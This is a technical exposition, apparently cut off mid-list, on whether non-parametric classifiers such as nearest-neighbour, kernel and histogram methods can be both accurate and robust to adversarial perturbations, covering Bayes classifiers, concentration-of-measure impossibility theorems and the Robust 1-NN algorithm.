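# Whether non-parametric classifiers can be both accurate and robust to adversarial perturbations, and what they must assume about the data

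## Accuracy, robustness and kinds of data distribution

A classifier is a function that assigns a label to an input. For example, it might label a row of medical measurements "sick" or "healthy", or a photograph "stop sign" or "no stop sign". It is adversarially robust if small, deliberately chosen changes to the input do not change the label. Many accurate classifiers are not robust. In *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026) trace the subject to work from 2014 and 2015 in which nearly imperceptible changes to pictures caused highly accurate image classifiers to mislabel them. They also list later attacks on traffic-sign recognition, speaker recognition and sentiment analysis of text.

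It is less clear why such inputs exist. The classes may lie very close together in real data, robustness may require more examples than accuracy does, or robust classifiers may exist that the usual training methods fail to find. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020), in *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?*, set out these possible explanations and study them through classifiers of unrestricted form. This approach is useful because, if a method can represent any classifier and has unlimited data, any remaining fragility must come from the data distribution or the learning rule.

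### The label probability and the Bayes classifier

In binary classification an input X, usually a point in d-dimensional space, arrives with a label Y, which is either +1 or −1. A fixed but unknown probability distribution generates such pairs independently of one another. Two things together describe it completely: how the inputs spread over the space, and the label probability

η(x) = P(Y = +1 | X = x),

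the chance that an input at x carries the label +1. This chance need not be 0 or 1. Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi, in *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition*, the standard textbook of 1996, give the case of a doctor who measures only the water content of a patient's body. Dehydration may come from drinking too little in hot weather or from severe diarrhoea, so the same measurement goes with different diagnoses on different occasions, and no classifier can be right every time.

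The Bayes classifier predicts the more probable label at each point, +1 where η(x) is at least 1/2 and −1 elsewhere. No classifier has a lower ordinary error, because at a point x the prediction +1 is wrong with probability 1 − η(x) and the prediction −1 with probability η(x), and the Bayes classifier always chooses the prediction less likely to be wrong. Disagreeing with it at x raises the probability of error there by |2η(x) − 1| and does not affect the error at other points. One can therefore choose the best prediction at each point without considering the predictions at nearby points.

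### The adversary and the robust error

An adversary may now move each input by a distance of at most r, the perturbation radius, before the classifier sees it. The distance can be the ordinary Euclidean one or, as in many experiments, the largest change in any single coordinate. Frank (2024), in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, spells out how much this adversary knows: both the classifier and the true label of the input. The robust error of a classifier f is the probability that such an adversary succeeds,

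Lᵣ(f) = P(some x′ with ‖x′ − X‖ ≤ r has f(x′) ≠ Y).

At r = 0 this is the ordinary error L₀(f). The formula compares the classifier's output at the moved point x′ with the label of the original point X. Whoever chooses r therefore assumes that a shift of that length does not change the input's true class.

Robust accuracy is one minus the robust error; the papers on non-parametric methods call it astuteness. An input contributes to it only if f labels the input correctly and keeps the same label throughout the ball of radius r around it. Stability by itself is cheap, since a classifier that always answers +1 is perfectly stable. Zhang and colleagues write the robust error as a sum that keeps the two requirements apart:

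Lᵣ(f) = L₀(f) + P(f(X) = Y, but some x′ within r of X has f(x′) ≠ f(X)).

The second term measures how many correctly labelled inputs a perturbation could move to the decision boundary, the surface where f switches from one label to the other. This term can be large even when L₀ is small, if the boundary passes through regions that contain many inputs.

A classifier with the lowest possible robust error at radius r is called an adversarial Bayes classifier, or an r-optimal classifier in the non-parametric papers. It is much harder to write down than the Bayes classifier, because the label at x affects whether every input within r of x is classified robustly. Suppose a classifier robustly labels one input +1 and another −1. In Euclidean space these inputs must lie more than 2r apart, since otherwise the balls of radius r around them would share a point that needs both labels. Choosing labels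 is therefore a geometric problem of deciding which inputs to classify robustly and which to leave in the gap between the classes. There may be several adversarial Bayes classifiers, and Frank cites proofs that at least one always exists.

### Adversarial training

A learner has only a sample of n labelled examples from the distribution. Finding the classifier with the fewest errors on that sample is computationally intractable, with or without an adversary. Learning algorithms therefore fit a real-valued function f by minimising a surrogate loss φ, a smoother substitute for the number of errors, and predict +1 where f is positive. The loss is a function of y·f(x), which is positive when the prediction is right and large when it is right by a wide margin. Under the exponential loss φ(α) = e^(−α), for example, an f(x) of magnitude 2 gives a loss of about 0.14 if its sign is correct and about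 7.4 if its sign is wrong.

Adversarial training, the usual way of making neural networks robust, minimises this loss at the worst perturbation of each training input. It looks for the f that makes the average over the sample of

max φ(yᵢ·f(x′)) over all x′ with ‖x′ − xᵢ‖ ≤ r

as small as possible. In practice the algorithm alternates. With f held fixed, it searches the ball around each training input for the point where the loss is highest; it then adjusts f to lower the loss at those points, and starts again. For a neural network the search inside the ball is only approximate. Even an exact search would leave a further doubt, because a low worst-case loss does not always bring a low robust error, and for convex losses such as the exponential there are distributions on which it fails to.

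### Methods whose form grows with the data

A parametric method fixes the form of its model before training. For example, it might assume that the d-dimensional inputs of each class follow a Gaussian distribution. Each class then needs d numbers for its mean and d(d + 1)/2 for its covariances, and the best classifier has a quadratic boundary. The learner approaches the Bayes error quickly if the assumption holds, but otherwise it may converge to a wrong boundary no matter how many examples it is given.

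A non-parametric method sets no such limit and can produce more complicated classifiers as the sample grows. The line between the two kinds is not sharp. Devroye and colleagues decline to define "parametric" formally, because one can interleave the digits of six numbers and call the result a single parameter. What matters is the size of the family of classifiers. Neural networks can be of either kind. A network of fixed size is parametric, but Devroye and colleagues point out that networks with one hidden layer can approach the Bayes error on every distribution if their parameters are well chosen.

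Most of the theory of robust non-parametric learning concerns weight-function classifiers. To label a point x, such a method gives each training example a weight wᵢ(x) between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to 1, and predicts the sign of the weighted sum of the labels, w₁(x)y₁ + … + wₙ(x)yₙ. A tie goes to −1. The weights may depend on where the training inputs lie but not on their labels. Three familiar methods fit this description:

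- The k-nearest-neighbour classifier gives weight 1/k to each of the k training inputs closest to x and nothing to the rest.
- A kernel classifier lets the weight fall off with distance. The weight of xᵢ is proportional to K(‖x − xᵢ‖/h), where the kernel K is a function such as e^(−u²) and the bandwidth h sets how far the influence of an example extends.
- A histogram classifier cuts the space into cubes and takes a majority vote among the training examples in the cube that contains x. In an empty cube it falls back on a default label.

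Nearest-neighbour, kernel and histogram classifiers can disagree on the same data. Suppose the training inputs are five points on a line, with label +1 at 0.1 and 0.2 and label −1 at 0.4, 0.45 and 0.8, and the input to classify is 0.26. Its three nearest neighbours are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1, so the 3-nearest-neighbour vote is +1. With the kernel e^(−u²) and bandwidth 0.1, the positive examples hold about four fifths of the weight, so the label is again +1. A histogram with cells of width 1/4 puts 0.26 in the cell from 0.25 to 0.5 with 0.4 and 0.45, so its label is −1. The closest example, at 0.2, doesn't count because it lies across the cell's edge. Devroye and colleagues give this insensitivity near cell edges as a reason to prefer kernels, and it matters more when an adversary can push inputs across those edges.

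### What Stone's theorem guarantees

A method is consistent if its ordinary error approaches that of the Bayes classifier as the sample grows. In the 1960s Thomas Cover and Peter Hart showed that the single-nearest-neighbour classifier errs, in the limit, at most twice as often as the Bayes classifier. But until 1977 nobody knew whether any method was consistent on every distribution, because earlier proofs all required restrictions on the data. Stone (1977), in *Consistent Nonparametric Regression*, proved that such methods exist by giving general conditions on the weights a method assigns to the training points and showing that some nearest-neighbour rules satisfy them.

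A weight-function classifier is consistent for every distribution of inputs and labels if its weights meet three conditions for every distribution of the inputs. First, the total weight of training inputs farther from x than any fixed distance must vanish as n grows, so that only nearby labels count. Second, the largest weight of any single example must also vanish, so that the vote averages over more and more labels and their randomness cancels. Third, the weighted average of any nonnegative quantity over the training inputs may not exceed, in expectation, a constant times its ordinary average, which stops the weights from favouring atypical inputs.

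A nearest-neighbour classifier is consistent if k grows without limit while k/n shrinks to zero. With k = √n, a sample of 10,000 gives 100 votes from the nearest 1 per cent of the data, and a sample of a million gives 1,000 votes from the nearest 0.1 per cent. A histogram with cubes of side h is consistent if h → 0 while nhᵈ → ∞, and the same condition on the bandwidth is enough for a large class of kernels. These results hold in finite-dimensional spaces. *Universal consistency and rates of convergence of multiclass prototype algorithms* (2020) notes that in more general metric spaces, the consistency of nearest neighbours depends on a further condition.

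The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and Devroye and colleagues show with a simple construction that no rate holds for every distribution. In their construction there are K equally likely inputs, and a coin toss fixes the label of each. The label is a function of the input, so the Bayes error is zero, but a learner can only guess the labels of inputs that are not in its sample. For some outcome of the tosses, its expected error after n examples is at least ½(1 − 1/K)ⁿ. With a hundred million examples and ten billion possible inputs, that bound is 0.495. A more elaborate version yields a single distribution on which a given method converges arbitrarily slowly, even when the inputs are uniform on an interval. Any guarantee about sample size must therefore assume something about η as well.

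Consistency also does not determine how a classifier performs under attack. Ordinary error depends only on a classifier's answers where inputs occur, but an adversary can move an input to a place where none occur. Suppose all inputs sit at two points, −1 and +1, each with its own label. A classifier that is right at those two points and wrong everywhere nearby has ordinary error 0 and, for any positive radius r, robust error 1. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri therefore define a separate property. A method is r-consistent if, as the sample grows, its robust accuracy at any radius slightly below r reaches at least the best value possible at r. They allow the slightly smaller radius because, when the classes lie exactly 2r apart, a finite sample may not be enough to locate the required boundary exactly.

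### Distributions with and without a density

Many theorems on robustness assume that the inputs have a density, a function whose integral over any region gives the probability of that region. Equivalently, any set of zero volume has zero probability. Such a distribution is called absolutely continuous with respect to Lebesgue measure, which is ordinary length, area or volume.

A Gaussian distribution has a density, the bell curve. So does the uniform distribution on a disc of radius 1, with density 1/π inside the disc and 0 outside. A point mass has no density, because a single point has zero area but positive probability. Points spread evenly along a circle in the plane have no density either, because the circle has zero area and contains all the data, even though no single point on it has positive probability. A mixture that has even a tenth of its probability on such a set also has no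 density. Digital images have pixels that take finitely many values, so strictly speaking their distribution is a collection of point masses, but adding a little Gaussian noise to any data produces a distribution with a density.

Research on ordinary accuracy assumed that the inputs have a density mainly for convenience. *On the L1 Convergence of Kernel Estimators of Regression Functions* makes this assumption, which allows a wide range of kernels, and compares its result with Stone's for nearest neighbours, which needs no density. Devroye and colleagues report that kernel classifiers developed similarly, with proofs for inputs with a density coming first and a theorem for all distributions following in 1989.

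Assuming that the data distribution has a density helps less when there is an adversary. The assumption ensures that a classifier's behaviour on a set of zero volume doesn't affect its ordinary error, but an adversary can make even the label at a single point matter. For example, if a classifier labels one point in the middle of a positive region −1, every input within r of that point becomes vulnerable, although the ordinary error is unchanged.

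Data that has a density can also be very uneven. On the interval from 0 to 1, the density 2x falls to zero at the left end, while 1/(2√x) grows without limit there. Results on sample size usually need stronger assumptions. Zhang and colleagues assume a "strong density", meaning that the inputs fill the whole cube [0,1]ᵈ and the density stays between two positive constants. The lower bound ensures that every small cell receives its share of the examples, so a learner can estimate η everywhere. The upper bound prevents a thin strip along the decision boundary from holding a large share of the probability. A Gaussian does not meet this assumption because its density approaches zero in the tails.

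A distribution is r-separated if its two classes lie more than 2r from each other. Some classifier then has robust error 0, which makes this the most favourable case for robustness. A distribution with a strong density cannot be r-separated unless one of the labels never occurs, because its inputs fill a cube and leave no empty space between the classes. Apart from that case, theorems under the two assumptions cover different distributions, and neither kind generalises the other.

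### When the most accurate classifier is the least robust

A density bounded above and below does not make the Bayes classifier robust. An example from Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri shows how badly it can do. Let the inputs be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, so that the density equals 1 everywhere, and let

η(x) = ½ + ½ sin(4πx/r).

(The printed version omits the factor ½ before the sine, so η would go below 0 and above 1. Adding the factor does not change the argument.) The label probability completes a full oscillation every r/2. With r = 0.1, it oscillates 20 times, and the Bayes classifier divides the interval into 40 stripes of width 0.025 with alternating labels.

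The Bayes classifier's ordinary error is the average of min(η, 1 − η), which is 1/2 − 1/π, or about 0.18, the lowest possible. But the part of the interval within r of any input is at least r long and contains stripes of both labels. The adversary can therefore always move the input to a stripe with the wrong label, so the classifier's robust accuracy is 0.

The classifier that answers +1 everywhere has ordinary accuracy 1/2, since half of the labels are +1. Its robust accuracy is also 1/2, because no perturbation changes its answers. No classifier has higher robust accuracy at this radius. If a classifier switches label anywhere, it is not robustly correct on any input within r of the switch. Those inputs fill a stretch at least r long, and losing them lowers robust accuracy by half the stretch's length on average. Choosing the switch's position to suit the oscillation recovers at most r/(4π)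 on each side, which is too little to make up for the loss.

Which classifier is preferable depends on the adversary's radius. On the same 40 stripes, the Bayes classifier has higher robust accuracy than the constant one when the radius is below about 0.006. At about 0.006, both have robust accuracy 1/2. At 0.0125, half the width of a stripe, the Bayes classifier's robust accuracy is almost zero.

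In this example, as the amount of data grows, a consistent method comes to agree with the Bayes classifier on nearly the whole interval. Once it gives the right label somewhere in each of the 40 stripes, every input lies within r of a point that the method labels differently, so the robust error is 1. More data therefore makes the method more accurate but leaves it with no robustness to this adversary, because it converges to the Bayes classifier, which is the wrong target when robustness is required.

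Zhang and colleagues measure robust error against the ordinary Bayes error and split the excess in two:

Lᵣ(f) − L₀(Bayes) = [Lᵣ(f) − lowest possible Lᵣ] + [lowest possible Lᵣ − L₀(Bayes)].

The second bracket does not depend on the learner, so more data cannot reduce it. In the oscillating example it equals 1/π, about 0.32. The first bracket is the learner's own shortfall, which in that example is zero for the constant classifier and tends to 1/2 for every consistent method. The brackets correspond to two questions about the data: whether a classifier with low robust error exists for the distribution and, if so, whether a learner can find it from examples alone.

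## Distributions on which no accurate classifier is robust (2018–2019), and the replies

In the oscillating example, an accurate classifier cannot be robust because the more probable label changes every fortieth of the interval. In 2018 several groups proved that the geometry of high-dimensional space can make this true even when every label is certain. Their theorems hold for classifiers of any form, so neither more data nor a better learning method can overcome the limit. But each theorem assumes something about how the inputs are distributed, and the later debate is mostly about whether real data satisfy that assumption.

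### The argument from Gaussian isoperimetry

Concentration of measure is the tendency of many high-dimensional distributions to put almost all of their probability close to any set that is not very small. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which dates from the 1970s, makes this precise for the standard Gaussian distribution, whose d coordinates are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. If a set has probability Φ(a), where Φ(t) is the probability that a single coordinate is below t, then the points within distance r of the set have probability at least Φ(a + r). A half-space attains this minimum. For example, the points whose first coordinate is below a have probability Φ(a), and moving the edge out by r gives Φ(a + r).

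Suppose the inputs with label +1 follow this distribution and a classifier labels 99 per cent of them correctly. The region where it answers −1 then has probability 1 per cent, which is Φ(−2.33). An adversary who can move inputs by a distance of up to r can push any input within r of that region into it, and such inputs have probability at least Φ(r − 2.33). This is 50 per cent at r = 2.33 and about 99 per cent at r = 4.65. The bound does not depend on the dimension d, but a typical input has length about √d. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, so the typical length is about 55, and moving an input by about 8 per cent of that is enough to make the classifier wrong on about 99 per cent of these inputs.

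Making the classifier more accurate improves its robustness only slowly. With one error in a million, the adversary can still cause errors on half of the inputs at r = 4.75. The argument does not rule out much smaller errors. If the two classes are Gaussians whose means lie 20 apart, the plane midway between them misclassifies about one input in 10²³, and its robust error at r = 4.65 is below one in ten million. The inequality limits how robust a classifier with a given error can be, while the positions of the classes determine how small that error can be.

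### Three assumptions about the data

The same reasoning works well beyond Gaussians. Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, assumes that the inputs of a class satisfy Talagrand's transportation inequality with some constant σ, which acts as the noise level of the class. Under this inequality, turning the class distribution into any other distribution requires moving its mass a root-mean-square distance of at most σ√(2D), where D is the relative entropy, a measure of how much the new distribution differs from the old one.

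A short proof turns this into a limit on robustness. Let b be the probability that the classifier mislabels an input of the class, and s the probability that the input is more than r away from every point with a wrong label. Restricting the class to the mislabelled inputs has relative entropy log(1/b), and restricting it to the safe ones has log(1/s). These two groups are at least r apart, so moving one onto the other costs at least r, while going by way of the whole class costs no more than the sum of the two bounds:

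r ≤ σ√(2 log(1/b)) + σ√(2 log(1/s)).

For a fixed error b, the safe share s must therefore shrink as r grows. Beyond r₀ = σ√(2 log(1/b)), it is at most exp(−(r − r₀)²/(2σ²)). This bound is somewhat less precise because it is general. For a standard Gaussian class and 1 per cent error, it limits robust accuracy to 1 per cent at r = 6.07, while the isoperimetric inequality gives the same limit at r = 4.65.

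The assumption holds for uniform distributions on spheres, for densities that fall off from their peak at least as fast as a Gaussian's, and for any image of such a distribution under a map that stretches distances by a bounded factor. It therefore covers the two concentric spheres that Gilmer and colleagues used when they opened this line of work earlier in 2018. Dohmatob also states a corollary for adversaries who change every coordinate slightly, with a critical radius smaller by a factor of √d, but this corollary cannot hold in general. Take a standard Gaussian class in 3,072 dimensions and a classifier that errs only where the first coordinate is below −2.33. If the adversary may change each coordinate by 0.11, the corollary implies that robust accuracy is below 1 per cent. The actual robust accuracy is nearly 99 per cent, because only the change to the first coordinate matters.

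Dohmatob's bound does not limit the robustness of a classifier that makes no errors. In the slides *Limits on Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (2019), Dohmatob acknowledges this, calls the assumptions very strong, and turns to a bound by Bhagoji and colleagues that depends only on the two classes. When the classes are equally likely, this bound comes from pairing as many positive inputs as possible with negative inputs at most 2r away. No classifier can be robustly right on both members of a pair, so the robust error is at least half the fraction paired.

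Two other theorems from 2018 also apply to perfect classifiers, because they start from a large set instead of a small error set. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes that the data come from a smooth generative model, which draws a standard Gaussian vector z with d coordinates and maps it to an image g(z). In the simplest case, moving z by some distance moves the image by at most L times that distance. If the classifier assigns each label to at most half of the images, then for each label the images with other labels have probability at least one half. By the isoperimetric inequality, more than 80 per cent of images lie within 2L of an image with a different label. After rescaling, a typical image has length at least √(d − 1), so the perturbation is small relative to the image when d is large and L is not.

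In this theorem, the altered image must be one that the model could generate. Allowing the adversary to leave the set of generated images makes little difference to the robustness a classifier can achieve. Fawzi and colleagues show this by changing a given classifier so that it labels every point like the nearest generated image. The new classifier withstands arbitrary perturbations up to at least half the size of those the old one withstood within the set.

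The third theorem makes no reference to Gaussians. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, scale pixel values to lie between 0 and 1, so that images are points in a d-dimensional unit cube. Each class has a density on the cube. Choose a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube's volume, and let U be the largest value of that class's density. With probability at least

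1 − U·e^(−πr²)/(2πr),

a random input from the class is either misclassified or within Euclidean distance r of a point with another label. (The published formula has 2π in the exponent, but the isoperimetric inequality behind it gives only π.) The proof is short. At least half of the cube carries other labels, so the points farther than r from that half have volume at most e^(−πr²)/(2πr), and the class can place at most U times that volume of probability there. If two classes each fill half of the cube evenly, U is 2 and the bound at r = 1 is 98.6 per cent, although the diagonal of a cube with 3,072 dimensions has length 55.

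The cube theorem is much weaker when r limits the change to each pixel, as in many image benchmarks. The same formula applies, but at the common radius of 8/255 it gives a negative number. Shafahi and colleagues note that some sets in the cube expand almost this slowly, so a better proof would not strengthen the theorem much.

### The bound on the density does the work

The strength of the cube theorem depends on U, so the theorem can be weak even for data with a density. Suppose that dark images have pixel values spread evenly and independently between 0 and ½, and light images between ½ and 1. Each class has a constant density over the region it fills, but that region is only a fraction 2⁻³⁰⁷² of the cube. U is therefore about 10⁹²⁵, and the bound stays below zero until r reaches about 26.

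These images do have a robust classifier, which adds up the pixel values and labels an image "light" if the total exceeds 1,536, half of the maximum. Dark images have totals of about 768, give or take 8, and a perturbation of length 12 can raise a total by at most 665. At r = 12 the adversary succeeds on fewer than one image in a billion. Absolute continuity alone therefore does not determine whether a robust classifier exists. The "strong density" assumption of Zhang and colleagues also needs careful interpretation in high dimensions, because the constant that bounds the density may be extremely large.

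Shafahi and colleagues also studied the effect of resolution by enlarging the images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels. They replaced each pixel with a b × b block of identical ones, which multiplies the dimension by b² and all distances between images by b. They proved that the limit on robustness also grows by a factor of b, so the larger images are no more fragile in principle. Ordinarily trained networks did become more fragile as the digits grew, but adversarially trained ones followed the predicted scaling, which suggests that training was the cause. Networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, were far easier to attack than those trained on the 56 by 56 digits, although the two kinds of image have about the same number of pixel values. Shafahi and colleagues attribute part of that difference to photographs being more spread out,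 with a smaller U.

### Learning without assumptions about the distribution

Even where a robust classifier exists, a learner must find it from examples. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, study this for inputs that are strings of d bits, of which the adversary may flip at most r. A fixed target function c gives every string its true label. They compare two definitions of robust error:

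- "Constant in the ball": the robust error Lᵣ, which compares f(x′) with the label of the original input, c(X).
- "Exact in the ball": the probability that some x′ within r of X has f(x′) ≠ c(x′), so that the classifier must match the true label of the altered input.

Under the constant definition, even the target function can fail. If the label is the parity of the bits, flipping any one bit changes it, so the target has robust error 1. Gourdeau and colleagues prefer the exact definition, under which the target always has robust error 0. However, this definition requires a learner to correctly label strings that may never occur in the data.

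Gourdeau and colleagues show with a small example that robust learning can be impossible. Suppose the first two bits of an input always agree and the other bits are random. The target is either "the first bit" or "the second bit". Both fit every possible sample, so ordinary learning succeeds at once. But flipping one of the first two bits turns any input into a string on which the two candidates disagree, so any classifier contradicts one of them on that string. Its robust errors against the two candidates therefore add up to at least 1, and against one of them the error is at least ½, however large the sample. By a similar construction, they prove that a family of target functions is robustly learnable on all distributions from a number of examples polynomial in d only if the family has at most two members and those members disagree on every string.

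Some robust learning is possible if the distribution is smooth enough. Gourdeau and colleagues call a distribution log-Lipschitz if flipping one bit changes the probability of a string by at most a constant factor, which rules out the example above. They show that on these distributions, monotone conjunctions (functions that are true when every bit in some chosen set is 1) can be robustly learned from polynomially many examples if the adversary can flip at most on the order of log d bits. Flipping that many bits changes the probability of a string by at most a factor polynomial in d.

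Against a stronger adversary, learning fails even on the uniform distribution. For example, two conjunctions of 60 bits each, with no bit in common, are each true for one string in 2⁶⁰. A sample of a billion examples will almost certainly contain only the label "false", so it won't distinguish them. But on about half of all inputs, an adversary who can flip 30 bits can make one conjunction true and leave the other false. Any classifier therefore has robust error of about ¼ or more against one of them.

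Even when a robust classifier exists, learning it can be computationally hard. Gourdeau and colleagues show this by taking any problem that is hard to learn, repeating each input bit many times and appending the correct label as one extra bit. A classifier that reads only the last bit is perfectly accurate, but the adversary can flip that bit. The adversary cannot change the majority in the repeated blocks, so a robust classifier exists, but learning it amounts to solving the original hard problem.

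### Measuring concentration in images

The theorems explain the fragility of image classifiers only if images are as concentrated as the assumptions require. Fawzi and colleagues fitted a generative model with 100 latent coordinates to CIFAR-10 and computed their bound for it. The bound implies that perturbations of at most 10 per cent of an image's norm can change any classifier's label on a quarter of the images. Perturbations of 0.2 per cent were enough to do this to an adversarially trained network, so the bound does not account for most of that network's fragility.

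In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) estimated, directly from images, the smallest probability that a set's r-neighbourhood can have when the set itself has probability at least α. This is a lower limit on the robust error, in the exact sense, of any classifier with ordinary error α or more. Since nobody can search all sets, they covered the dense clusters of training images with boxes, treated everything outside the boxes as the error set, and used test images to estimate the probability of its r-neighbourhood. They proved that such estimates converge to the true value if the number of boxes and the sample size grow together at suitable rates.

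On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, they found a set that contained 5.94 per cent of the test images and grew to 18.13 per cent when its neighbourhood was included. For a fairer comparison with a well-known adversarially trained network, they also looked for a set about as large as the network's ordinary error of 12.70 per cent. That set grew from 14.22 to 29.21 per cent, whereas attacks on the network succeeded on 52.96 per cent of images. On MNIST the gap was small, with 8.28 per cent for the expanded set and 10.70 per cent for the network. A better search could only find sets that grow less, so concentration alone cannot explain the network's robust error on CIFAR-10. *Improved Estimation of Concentration* continued the search with half-spaces in 2021.

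These estimates probably make robustness look easier than it is. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, note that concentration does not depend on labels. For two Gaussian classes, the set that grows least is a half-space on the far side of one class, where all points share a label and no sensible learner would err. They therefore searched only among sets of images on which human annotators tended to disagree, since trained networks err on such images too. This gave much lower limits on robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 than the earlier estimates. They conclude that ambiguous images may explain more of the remaining fragility than concentration does.

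### Data confined to a small volume

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, asked what a distribution must look like if a robust classifier exists. They place the data inside a ball of radius 1, at least r from its edge. If some classifier has robust error at most δ, then at least one class has probability 1 − δ or more on a set of volume at most C·e^(−dr), where C is the volume of the region the classifier assigns to that class. This holds because the robustly classified inputs lie at least r inside that region. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, which relates the volume of a set to that of its enlargement, the part of the region at least r inside has at most (1 − r)ᵈ times the volume of the whole.

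This necessary condition is weaker than it looks. With d = 3,072 and r = 0.1, the inner part has less than 10⁻¹³³ of the volume, but shrinking a ball's radius by a tenth in that dimension also leaves less than that fraction of its volume. Small volume is also not sufficient, since all the classes could occupy the same small set.

Their sufficient condition also requires separation between the classes. Each class k must have a set Sₖ that contains at least 1 − δ of its probability, and at most a share γ of the class may lie within 2r of the other classes' sets. Then there is a classifier with robust error at most δ + γ. It predicts k within r of Sₖ, with an adjustment where these neighbourhoods overlap. When δ = γ = 0, the condition amounts to r-separation, so the theorem extends that favourable case to classes that overlap a little.

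One of their examples is set on a sphere, for which Shafahi and colleagues proved a theorem like the one for the cube. Points in the first class have distances from a point P that are uniform between 0 and 0.1, so their density rises without limit towards P. The second class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. A plane that cuts off the cap around P classifies both classes correctly. At r = 0.01 the adversary can push across the plane only the tenth of the first class nearest the edge and, in high dimensions, almost none of the second, so the robust error is about 5 per cent.

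This is consistent with the theorems of 2018. The bounds on the sphere and the cube both subtract a term proportional to the peak of the density, which is infinite here. Pal and colleagues prove only that a robust classifier exists, so their result is also compatible with those on how hard it can be to find one. *Concave Certificates* (2026) derives a necessary and sufficient condition of this kind, but for a particular classifier on a finite sample, not for new inputs.

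Researchers have not settled whether real images behave like the favourable examples. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) reduced photographs to a series of lower resolutions, which changed the dimension but not the content. As resolution rose, the volume occupied by each class shrank exponentially, contrary to what most of the impossibility theorems assume. Attacks nevertheless became easier on every kind of network they tried. They leave open whether the cause is the data or the architecture of the networks. Some recent negative results concern the architecture. For example, *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies isoperimetry to the group of rotations and proves that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial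 examples. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that concentration of measure is unlikely to explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

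## Nearest neighbours and a new target for robust learning (2018–2019)

Even when a robust classifier exists, a standard learning method may not find it. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017, final version 2018) studied this problem for k-nearest neighbours in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*. They define a classifier's robustness radius at an input as the distance from that input to the closest point that the classifier labels differently. Robustness at radius r is the probability that a random input has a robustness radius of at least r, whether or not the classifier labels it correctly.

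"Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples" (2018) likens vulnerability to adversarial perturbations that persists with unlimited data to bias, and vulnerability caused by too small a sample to variance. Most of its theory concerns unlimited data, where the robustness of a k-nearest-neighbour classifier depends on how k, the number of neighbours used, grows with the sample size n.

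### Few neighbours fail where labels are noisy

Wang and colleagues prove that if k stays fixed while n grows, the robustness radius shrinks to zero at every input x where the data have a density, η is continuous near x, and η(x) lies strictly between 0 and 1. They remark that the same result holds for data on a smooth lower-dimensional surface, with a longer proof.

The argument uses many disjoint balls inside a tiny neighbourhood of x. With enough data, each ball contains at least k training points, so the k nearest neighbours of its centre all lie inside it, and their labels are independent of those in the other balls. For each centre, there is some fixed chance that all k neighbours are labelled +1, and some fixed chance that all are labelled −1. With enough balls, both cases almost certainly occur, so the classifier predicts both labels within a tiny distance of x.

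For example, let η be 0.9 everywhere. The Bayes classifier always predicts +1, and its robust accuracy is 90 per cent at any radius. A single-nearest-neighbour classifier copies the closest label, so 44 balls are enough for a 99 per cent chance that at least one centre is classified as −1. Its ordinary accuracy tends to 82 per cent, but its robust accuracy tends to zero. With k = 5, the chance of five wrong labels in one ball is 1 in 100,000, so the same 99 per cent chance requires about 460,000 balls. A larger fixed k therefore only delays the failure.

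This result requires label noise. If η is exactly 0 or 1 throughout the region around an input, k-nearest neighbours with any fixed k is robust there once the sample is large enough.

### Many neighbours approach the Bayes classifier

To be robust at x, the method must give the right answer at every point within r of x at once. Wang and colleagues obtain this by making k so large that, with high probability, the labels in every ball containing k training points average close to their expected value. Their condition is

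k ≥ C₁ · √(d·n·log n + n·log(1/δ)) / Δ,

where d is the dimension, C₁ a constant and δ controls the probability of failure. The margin Δ says how far η must stay from ½. With probability at least 1 − 3δ, the classifier then has robustness radius r at every x that passes the following test. Around each point x′ within r of x, take the smallest ball that holds probability p, where p is slightly more than k/n. Throughout all these balls η must exceed ½ + Δ, or throughout all of them it must lie below ½ − Δ.

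As n grows, Δ and p can both shrink to zero if k grows faster than √(n log n) but more slowly than n. Under some continuity conditions, the inputs that pass the test then fill the region where the Bayes classifier has robustness radius r.

These values of k are large. Without C₁, δ and Δ, the formula gives 174 neighbours for 2,000 points in the plane. For 2,000 images of 784 pixels, it gives about 3,450, more than the whole sample. Wang and colleagues left open whether so many neighbours are necessary.

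Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, later answered the question for a related target, which extends the Bayes classifier to places without data by using its label at the nearest place with data. Nearest neighbours converge to this target if k/n → 0 and k/log n → ∞. A k of order log n is too small. In their counterexample, inputs are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and η(x) = x. For a million points, log n is about 14. Where η is 0.6, a vote among 15 neighbours is wrong about one time in five, so every small neighbourhood there contains wrong answers. If k is multiplied by a constant, the same problem occurs where η is closer to ½.

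### Robust 1-NN

Since the required k is impractical, Wang and colleagues changed the training set instead. Their Robust 1-NN algorithm classifies by the single nearest neighbour, but first removes points so that differently labelled ones are more than a distance s apart. (They write r for this distance.) It works in four steps:

1. For each training point, average the labels, coded 0 and 1, of its 3·log(2n/δ)/Δ² nearest neighbours. If the average is within Δ of ½, the point has no confident label; otherwise its confident label is the majority.
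2. Mark the point if its own label equals its confident label and every training point within s has that same confident label.
3. Keep all marked points, and as many others as possible without leaving two differently labelled points within s of each other.
4. Run single-nearest-neighbour classification on what remains.

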